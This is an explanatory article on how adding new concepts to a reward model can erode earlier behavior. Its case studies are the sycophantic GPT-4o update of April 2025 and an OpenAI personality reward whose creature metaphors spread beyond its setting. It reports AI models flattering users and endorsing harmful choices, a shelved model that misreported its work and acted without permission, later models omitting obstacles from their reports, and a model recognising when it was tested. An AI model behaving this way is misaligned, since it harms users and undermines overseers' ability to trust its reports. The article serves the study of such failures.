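# Preserving earlier learned behavior when new concepts are added to a reward model

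## What a reward model learns and how an update can change it

A reward model is a learned function that takes an input and an output, such as a question and a chatbot's answer, and returns a score for how good the output is. Developers use the score to train a second system, called the policy, to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The policy is the chatbot or the controller of a robot. Developers use this approach because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, even though most people can pick the better of two answers.

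Developers usually revise their reward models over time. They may want a chatbot to be briefer, to follow a new safety rule, or to give more weight to what users like. A concept is a distinct thing that the reward should respond to, such as honesty, brevity, or a robot's distance from a wall. The existing model has usually passed a round of tests before a developer adds a new concept. The addition can change behavior that those tests covered without anyone intending it or noticing.

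Rewards can also come from models that write a critique of the output, or from fixed rules such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct, as Wu (2025) describes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*. Single-number scores remain the most common because they are simple and fit directly into reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding what it produces.

### From comparisons to scores

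A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same input and a label marking which is better. The labels may come from paid raters, users or another AI model. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

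To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their match results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). A pair that the model ranks backwards changes the parameters much more than a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which adds almost nothing to this loss.

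The function r is usually a language model with one part added. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard construction, which starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions and adds a linear layer, the reward head, that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. The layers beneath the reward head process the text for every concept, which will matter for forgetting.

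A preference pair doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two replies to a medical question and picks the longer, more cautious one over a short one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't determine how much the rater valued caution or concision, so many scoring functions fit the same data. These functions can rank every training pair the same way and still rank other pairs differently. A later update can therefore move a reward model from one of these functions to another without causing any errors on the old training pairs that would reveal the change.

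### Why a shift in scores is not lost behavior

Suppose an update raises the score of every answer to one prompt by the same constant c. The difference between any two answers is then

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B),

exactly as before. Every ranking for that prompt survives, and so does every Bradley-Terry probability. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Zhao draws the practical conclusion that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, and that its raw scores have no meaning as absolute grades.

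The same holds for the policy, at least in theory. In the usual set-up the policy maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is there to limit overoptimization, which means training a policy so hard on an imperfect reward that scores rise while real quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues write the best possible policy under this objective as

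π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the reference policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the two factors cancel and the best policy stays the same.

So a change in an answer's score does not by itself show that the reward model has lost earlier behavior. But an otherwise harmless shift matters if another part of the system uses the raw score, such as a filter that discards every answer scoring below zero. Stretching the scores also matters. Doubling them all keeps every ranking, but in the formula it has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its reference.

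Different reward changes are harmless for a robot, because its actions affect the situations it meets next. According to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), two rewards have the same optimal policies under any environment dynamics if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here Φ is any bounded function that gives each state a value, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Any other added term will, for some reward and some environment, make every previously optimal policy suboptimal. A new concept for a robot is nearly always a term of this second kind. It is meant to change the optimal behavior in some situations, and the difficulty is limiting the change to those situations.

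### Five ways to add a concept

Developers have several routes to a reward that responds to something new, and each puts earlier behavior at risk in its own way.

- Retrain the reward model on all the data, old and new together. The fresh run can settle on different parameters with different mistakes, and the new pairs dilute the old ones.
- Fine-tune the existing model on the new pairs only. Nothing in the training loss now penalizes a mistake on an old pair.
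- Add a weighted signal, so that the total becomes r(x, y) + w·s(x, y), where s might be a predicted thumbs-up from the user. The old reward stays intact, but the sum reverses any old ranking whose margin is smaller than w times the signal's preference for the other answer.
- Edit the weights directly, changing a few chosen parameters by calculation instead of by ordinary training. Other inputs pass through the same parameters, so their scores can move as well.
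- Freeze the old reward and learn an additive correction, a separate term whose only job is to change the old score where the new concept calls for it. The correction can take nonzero values on cases that have nothing to do with the concept.

The weighted signal and the additive correction both leave the old function unchanged and add something to it. The signal usually exists already for its own purpose, and the developer chooses only its weight. The developer trains the correction to fix the old reward's known errors, and can also train it to stay near zero everywhere else.

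### Forgetting through shared parameters

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier learned performance caused by later training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that it happens when training on task B changes weights that matter for task A. In their experiments, networks learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in one fixed way, and ordinary training on a second scrambling then ruined their performance on the first. In a harder test that rotated through ten Atari games, an agent trained with plain gradient descent never learned to play more than one. Interleaving data from all the tasks avoids the problem because training then adjusts the weights for every task at once. Researchers have since developed many other ways to reduce forgetting.

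For a reward model the mechanism fits in one line. Take a new preference pair and an old one, and call the score difference within each pair its gap. One small step of gradient descent on the new pair changes the old pair's gap by approximately

η · (1 − sigmoid(new gap)) · (∇ old gap · ∇ new gap),

where η is the step size and the last factor is the dot product of two gradients. It measures how far the parameter changes that widen the new gap also widen the old one. If the two pairs relied on entirely separate parameters, it would be zero and the old verdict would be safe. They share most of a language model, so it generally isn't zero. When it is positive the new lesson reinforces the old one. When it is negative the old margin shrinks at each step, and after enough steps the ranking reverses.

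This kind of conflict seems to be common. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares language models' gradients, parameter by parameter, on material the models had already mastered and on new material. It reports that the gradients conflict for 50% to 75% of parameters, and that the parameters that help are generally too weak to make up for it.

A reward model may still hold the knowledge behind a verdict after the verdict has changed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. When half of the rules were deleted, the models soon almost stopped producing them, yet they could still interpret those rules in a text and use them to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more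 training. A model trained on bilingual text and then on only one of the languages showed the same pattern. These models generated text, so applying the result to reward models is a guess, but it is plausible because a small change near the reward head could overturn verdicts while the layers below still register everything they used to.

Studies disagree about how badly policies forget. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes substantially less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because it trains the model on its own current outputs. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large pretrained robot models learn one task after another by reinforcement learning, although forgetting returned when the experimenters removed any one of the factors that contributed to this result. However, *RL Forgets!* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting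 under both kinds of training in models that handle images and text. The usual penalty for drifting from the old policy did not help there, since it measures drift only on the new task's data. The optimistic results offer little reassurance about reward models, which normally learn by supervised training on a fixed set of pairs, the kind of training that caused more forgetting in these comparisons.

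### Counting the verdicts that an update breaks

A negative flip is a case that the old version of the reward model got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in average accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of positive and negative flips, so it hides most of the individual changes.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer tests an old and a new reward model on the same 1,000 preference pairs.

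| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, a net gain that combines 80 positive flips with 60 negative ones. The negative flips are 6% of all the pairs and 7.5% of the 800 that the old model ranked correctly.

Both percentages are called flip rates or something similar, and the literature uses both denominators. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide by all cases, which gives 6% here. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, divide by the cases that the old model got right. Their compatibility score is the share of those cases that the new model still gets right, here 740 out of 800, or 92.5%. The two flip rates are close when the old model was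 very accurate and far apart when it was poor, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

Real updates can be much worse than the invented one. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples, then trained another on 5,000. The second scored higher on a standard measure of accuracy, 0.77 against 0.68, but got wrong 60% of the cases the first had got right. They also ran a game in which people decided when to trust an AI assistant's advice. Halfway through, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of mistake, teams did worse than those whose assistant had not changed, because the players had to relearn when to rely on it.

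Some flips have nothing to do with the content of an update. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one model with the other causes negative flips on about 5% of all cases, even though the replacement has learned nothing new. Their closest experiment to adding a concept doubled the number of categories from 500 to 1,000. On images from the original 500, negative flips came to 8.05% of all cases, or about 10% of those the old classifier had right. Neither experiment used a reward model. Still, choosing the better of two answers is also a classification task, so a developer who retrains a reward model from scratch should expect some background rate of flips before attributing them to the new concept. Statistical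 tests can assess whether a given count is larger than chance would produce.

Some reversals are also intended. If a new safety rule ranks a refusal above a detailed answer that used to be preferred, the old label is out of date and the model should reverse its preference. Counting reversals therefore makes sense only for cases whose right answer the new concept doesn't change. The cases where an update must preserve the model's earlier preferences are called its protected set, and someone has to choose them.

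### Scores, rankings and behavior

"Preserving what the model learned" can mean keeping its scores, its rankings of tested pairs, or the behavior of the policy trained with it. Keeping every score is the strictest requirement on the reward model itself, and it is stricter than necessary because adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt does no harm. Most checks of a reward model measure whether it keeps the rankings of tested pairs. Users encounter the policy's behavior, which can change even when all those rankings stay the same.

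A second example, also with invented numbers, has three answers to one prompt. The developer has tested only the pair A and B, and an update then raises the score of C. The last two columns apply the formula for the best policy, with β set to 1 and a reference policy that produces all three answers equally often.

| Answer | Old score | New score | Policy's share before | Policy's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
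| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50.6% | 33.1% |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| C | 1.5 | 2.5 | 30.7% | 54.7% |

The reward model still ranks A over B by the same margin, but C now scores highest, and the policy gives it more than half the time. The developer could not have detected this change by testing only A against B. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the switch to C is nearly total, and the share of A falls from 99.3% to 0.7%.

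Even a reward model that keeps every ranking, tested or not, can train a different policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward, then made a version that ranked all outputs identically but with smaller gaps between scores. When they trained a chatbot with this version, true reward rose significantly more slowly than with less accurate reward models, which correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the chatbot's own outputs. Reinforcement learning depends on score differences among the outputs a policy is likely to produce, so tiny differences give it a weak training signal. An update that shrank the gaps this way would not harm a product that uses best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order matters there.

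A reward model can also lose a ranking without the policy losing the corresponding behavior. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified policy that wrong scores barely affect training if they fall on outputs the policy almost never produces. Some errors even help by steering the policy away from mediocre answers where it would otherwise get stuck. In experiments, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to measure true quality. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They measured improvement, not whether particular old behaviors survived. Still, the result makes ranking accuracy a weak basis for predicting what a policy will do after an update, and training the policy and testing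 it is more reliable.

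## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a user-feedback signal added to the reward

Testing a trained policy only helps if the tests cover the behavior that changes. In April 2025 OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on a new version of GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and then released it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then described its training and release process in some detail.

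According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday, they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

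OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell "shit on a stick", and it said it was proud of someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. These reports show how bad the replies could get, but not how often this happened among the 500 million people who, by OpenAI's count, were using ChatGPT each week.

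OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and nobody at the company had decided to make the chatbot more flattering. The update should therefore have preserved the chatbot's earlier candor.

### What OpenAI added to the reward

To train each new version of a ChatGPT model, OpenAI first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The signals and their weights shape how the chatbot behaves. Staff often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate that model for launch.

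The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. For the feedback change, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with the answer. Meta also uses signals from users to train its chat characters. But a thumbs-up records only that somebody liked a reply when they read it. A person with a weak business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and discover the problem months later. OpenAI conceded in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

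In the longer account, OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift.

This failure differs from catastrophic forgetting. OpenAI reported that the primary signal lost influence but did not report any damage to it, so retesting the old reward model by itself would not reveal the problem.

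### How two safe changes can add up to a harmful one

Some invented numbers make the diagnosis easier to follow. A user asks for an opinion of a poor plan, and the chatbot could give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.4 higher. The feedback signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If feedback gets a share w of the total weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the candid reply's lead in the combined reward is

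0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w = 0.4 − 0.9w.

Candor gets a higher reward than flattery when the feedback weight w is below 4/9 (about 44%), and a lower one when w is above that.

Now suppose a developer gives feedback a weight of 30%, which looks comfortably safe. Another team makes an unrelated change that halves the primary signal's gap, from 0.4 to 0.2. For example, replies might now draw on remembered details about the user, and the primary reward model might be worse at telling warmth from flattery in such replies. The last column of the table uses the previous section's formula for the best policy, with β set to 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the two replies equally often.

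| Change made | Candid reply's lead | Reply the reward prefers | Policy's share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.40 | Candid | 1.8% |
| Feedback at 30% weight | +0.13 | Candid | 21.4% |
| Primary gap halved | +0.20 | Candid | 11.9% |
| Both | −0.01 | Flattering | 52.5% |

With both changes, the lead is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3, or −0.01. Either change alone would leave the lead positive, but together they make it negative. Halving the primary gap lowers the feedback weight at which the ranking flips from 44% to 29%, just under the 30% that the developer had chosen.

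Two teams that checked only which reply ranked first would each approve their own change. They could have spotted the problem by measuring the top reply's margin, which feedback alone cuts by two thirds. They could also have tested the policy, which in this example already flatters the user in a fifth of its replies while the reward model still passes its ranking test. It makes sense for a developer who plans to combine several changes to record how much each change reduces each important margin, as well as whether the ranking stays the same.

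The example makes OpenAI's account plausible but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor the scores. A single reward can also cause unwanted behavior on its own. For example, a later OpenAI reward for one ChatGPT personality spread words for creatures into settings where nobody had asked for them.

### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including on the tests of behavior. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as the mirroring of users and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. In the previous section's terms, candor was missing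 from the protected set. Georgetown Law points out that researchers had already published datasets for measuring sycophancy, so OpenAI could have started with those.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI did not separately explain why these tests missed the change. They probably missed it because a sycophantic conversation can go badly without anyone asking for anything forbidden, as when the user proposes something unwise and the chatbot agrees. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It ran tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks, and exercises in which people try to provoke harmful behavior, mainly on frontier models and risky new products. It had expected the April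 release to be a fairly subtle update.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. The users seemed to like it. OpenAI later wrote that these tests lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This suggests a further problem, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up and was now using the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people reward flattery when they click, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. The A/B results therefore couldn't distinguish a better chatbot from one that had learned to please, which is the situation that overoptimization produces.

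Only the spot checks by OpenAI's own experts produced a warning. Before a launch, experienced model designers talk at length with the new version, partly to catch what the automated tests miss. Some of them thought the updated model's behavior felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, even though people at the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

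Offline test scores were good and trial users liked the update, but a few expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The test results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because the offline tests did not measure the relevant behavior and the A/B tests shared a bias with the new reward. The expert testers' impressions were independent of both sets of tests.

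### How well the evidence supports the explanation

OpenAI offered its diagnosis as an early assessment and never published an ablation, an experiment that retrains the model with one change left out to measure its effect. Three changes are known by name. Leaving out each in turn would have taken three more training runs, and testing every combination would have meant comparing eight models, including one with none of the changes. Without such experiments, nobody outside the company can tell whether the feedback signal would have caused the problem alone, or whether the problem would have appeared without it. The rollback doesn't answer these questions because it removed all the changes at once.

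Memory may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make the problem worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The system prompt, which isn't part of the reward, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. That would help explain why a new prompt improved behavior so much on the Sunday night, although a prompt can also suppress a habit that came from training.

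It is also unclear how new the feedback signal was. The first explanation describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, and attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback in this update. The second describes an additional reward signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way, but adding a new signal would be a different mistake from giving an existing one too much weight.

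Still, the feedback explanation has fairly good support. OpenAI's staff could see the training set-up, and the chatbot changed as one would expect if approval were rewarded. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, separately said that the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. Georgetown Law also cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, which used 266 common misconceptions and found that preference models often favored a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. That finding complicates the explanation slightly, because a primary reward model trained on human preferences might also favor flattery in some cases. If so, it may have favored candor only narrowly before the update.

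All the published observations concern the policy. OpenAI released no reward scores, from before or after the update, for candid and flattering answers, so outsiders can't calculate a negative flip rate for the reward or even confirm that any ranking reversed.

### What critics wanted and what OpenAI promised

The programmer Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin", and the second was much fuller. Georgetown Law was still dissatisfied in July 2025, noting that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Its open questions included which metrics OpenAI used internally, how the update had scored on them compared with earlier models, what score a model needed for release, and who had approved the update. The update's scores and the release threshold would show whether the old tests had contained a weak signal that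 people overlooked or no signal at all.

Georgetown Law also connected the incident to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to a *Financial Times* report that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. This connection is circumstantial. Shorter testing generally makes a missed regression more likely, but according to OpenAI, no deployment test measured the behavior, and running the same tests for longer would not have changed that.

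OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or people's judgment, even when A/B results look good. This reform bears most directly on what happened, since it would have given weight to the testers who thought the model felt off. The company also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, better offline and A/B tests, and notes on known limitations with each incremental update.

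Most of these reforms concern how OpenAI tests and announces a model. It was vaguer about the reward itself. It said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy and revise its use of feedback to favor long-term satisfaction. It did not rule out using thumbs-up data as a training reward, and it did not commit to measuring how much a new signal dilutes the existing ones. Better release tests can catch a diluted reward, but only after the developer has paid for the training run.

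### Behavior tests that can stop a release

By September 2026, OpenAI had gone further than its promise in one respect. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model built to carry out long tasks on its own, lists an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model. Alignment here means how well a model keeps to what people want from it.

Later that month the company dropped a finished model because of such tests, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been days or weeks from launch. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said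 that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

In an encouraging contrast with April 2025, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on specific behaviors, found that two had become worse, and did not let gains elsewhere outweigh these regressions. Neither Zeff nor Ray attributes the regressions to a change in the reward, so the episode is evidence about release testing, not about how the behavior was lost.

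The results for OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, were less clear-cut. OpenAI published the models' system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the card as showing that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adjusted what the models would refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly fixed the problem. Again, the card's summary does not trace the regressions to a reward change.

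OpenAI therefore released one model with known regressions two months after shelving another. That is reasonable if the released model's regressions were milder, since a rule against any regression would block almost every update. But it makes it more important to know where the threshold lies, a question Georgetown Law had raised in 2025.

Hands-on use still reveals problems that don't show up in benchmark scores. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers found the new models getting stuck in unproductive loops, stopping before a task was done and giving confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believed some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements but agreed that the experience could be better.

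Mowshowitz raises a harder objection to relying on behavior tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. If a model acts differently in tests, a stable score may hide a decline in ordinary use, and Mowshowitz reads the two models' similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment at OpenAI is getting worse. That inference is debatable, because recognizing a test doesn't always change how a model behaves in it. But a release test can protect earlier behavior only as far as the model behaves the same way after release. In 2025 OpenAI had no test for the behavior that changed, and adding one would have helped a lot. When a model can tell that it is being tested, the developer also needs evidence from real use.

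## The Nerdy personality reward: a style meant for one setting that spread to others

OpenAI also learned from real use that a reward meant for one ChatGPT personality had changed how its models wrote in others. The personalities are preset styles that users pick from a menu, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models to play this part, using a reward signal that applied only under the Nerdy prompt. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the signal happened to give high scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The metaphors then appeared in conversations with people who had never chosen Nerdy.

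The habit did little harm, though one user in the online discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* complained that the model's quirks "irritate me like a tiny chaos goblin". Mentions of goblins are much easier to count than flattery, so OpenAI could trace the habit through its training data and reward scores, and it published more evidence than it did about the sycophantic update of GPT-4o.

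### Tracing the habit to a reward

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

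GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which implies about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The remaining third of goblin mentions came from outside Nerdy.

The word "goblin" was concentrated in responses from the Nerdy personality, whereas an internet trend would have spread it more evenly. The Nerdy prompt partly explained this because it asked for playful language. But the word had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying it.

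To find out what, it audited the reward signals. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI took outputs that the model had generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In its simplest form, the comparison for one signal is

uplift = average score of outputs with a creature word − average score of outputs without one.

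Keeping the task the same is important because requests for fantasy stories might lead to both goblins and high scores. Comparing across tasks would then make a difference between the requests look like an effect of the reward.

The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. Its uplift for creature words was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the datasets were independent, a signal with no real tendency either way would show positive uplift in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. A fluke is somewhat more likely than that because OpenAI was looking for the most suspicious of several signals. OpenAI did not publish the size of the uplift, which would help show whether the result was a fluke.

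The audit also doesn't show exactly what the signal rewarded. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably livelier in other ways, so the signal may have rewarded playfulness in general. A developer could check by replacing only the word "goblin" with a plainer one and scoring the reply again. Reinforcement learning makes the whole rewarded output more likely, including any goblin in it, so the policy could learn to mention goblins even if the signal rewarded only playfulness.

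### The spread beyond Nerdy

The audit explained why mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared in samples with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

On paper this should not happen. The total reward has the form

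r(x, y) + n(x) · s(x, y),

where s is the Nerdy signal and n(x) is 1 if the prompt x includes the Nerdy instructions and 0 if it doesn't. The formula for the best policy in the first section works separately for each prompt, so wherever n(x) is 0 the added signal changes nothing. But a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. A training step that makes goblins more likely after the Nerdy prompt can make them more likely after other prompts too, in the same way that learning a new preference can damage an old one. As with the GPT-4o update, retesting the old reward would not have revealed the problem.

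Of two changes in "the same relative proportion", one can be far easier to see than the other. The numbers below, for 100,000 responses with at most one goblin in each, are invented, except that the final counts match the shares OpenAI published.

| | Nerdy prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,500 | 97,500 |
| Goblins before training | 50 (2%) | 25 (0.03%) |
| Goblins after training | 200 (8%) | 100 (0.1%) |

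Both rates quadruple, but someone who read 100 ordinary responses from the new model would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no goblins.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an outside tester's hour of simple one-turn experiments, such as asking for a creature whose name starts with G or for a fantasy and adventure topic to discuss. GPT-5.5 produced no goblins, which the tester took as evidence that the goblin habit did not come from reward training. OpenAI later attributed the habit to a reward. One commenter, whose instructions to the chatbot asked for a wry sense of humor, had seen goblins every other turn. The post also quotes Arena, a service that tracked the words in its own traffic, as saying that GPT models' use of the words had changed over time and that it had not instructed the models to avoid them.

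The spread was uneven in use. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI's chart shows that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. So the nearly equal rise that OpenAI saw during training can't explain the whole change between the two releases. The models may have differed in other ways, and a prompt that asks for businesslike answers probably suppresses whimsy whatever its source.

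OpenAI published no ablation here either, so another change in the data or rewards could in principle have raised both mention rates. Still, the evidence that the Nerdy reward was responsible is stronger than the evidence that the thumbs-up signal was responsible in GPT-4o, because OpenAI measured the Nerdy reward's preference directly and then saw the policy change in the direction that preference predicted.

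### Rewarded outputs as training data

Shared parameters are only one route by which the habit could spread. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that runs through the training data:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Some of those outputs become example answers for supervised fine-tuning.
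5. A model trained on the examples uses the word even more readily.

Outputs can also re-enter training as preference data. In either case, a later model can learn the habit without receiving the reward that started it, and removing that reward leaves the existing examples in the dataset.

This is probably why GPT-5.5 kept the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, to simplify the options and improve responses, according to its release note, reposted by the website devicebase. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but we can learn little about the training from that drop, because retiring a personality removes a prompt and does not by itself change the model's parameters. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI searched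 GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The habit may have begun before the Nerdy reward. The language blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found "gremlin" in a personal chat with GPT-4o from November 2024, a year before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before the company noticed it. A single chat is weak evidence, especially since engineers have long blamed gremlins for unexplained faults. But an earlier origin would be consistent with the loop, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a word the model already produces sometimes.

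For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes, a later model without goblins would not show how much each one had contributed. For GPT-5.5, it relied on an instruction in Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public when OpenAI posted part of Codex on GitHub. PC Gamer called this approach a band aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5 because an instruction leaves the learned habit in place. Changing the reward and the data does address the cause for later models.

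### Controlled experiments with a goblin habit

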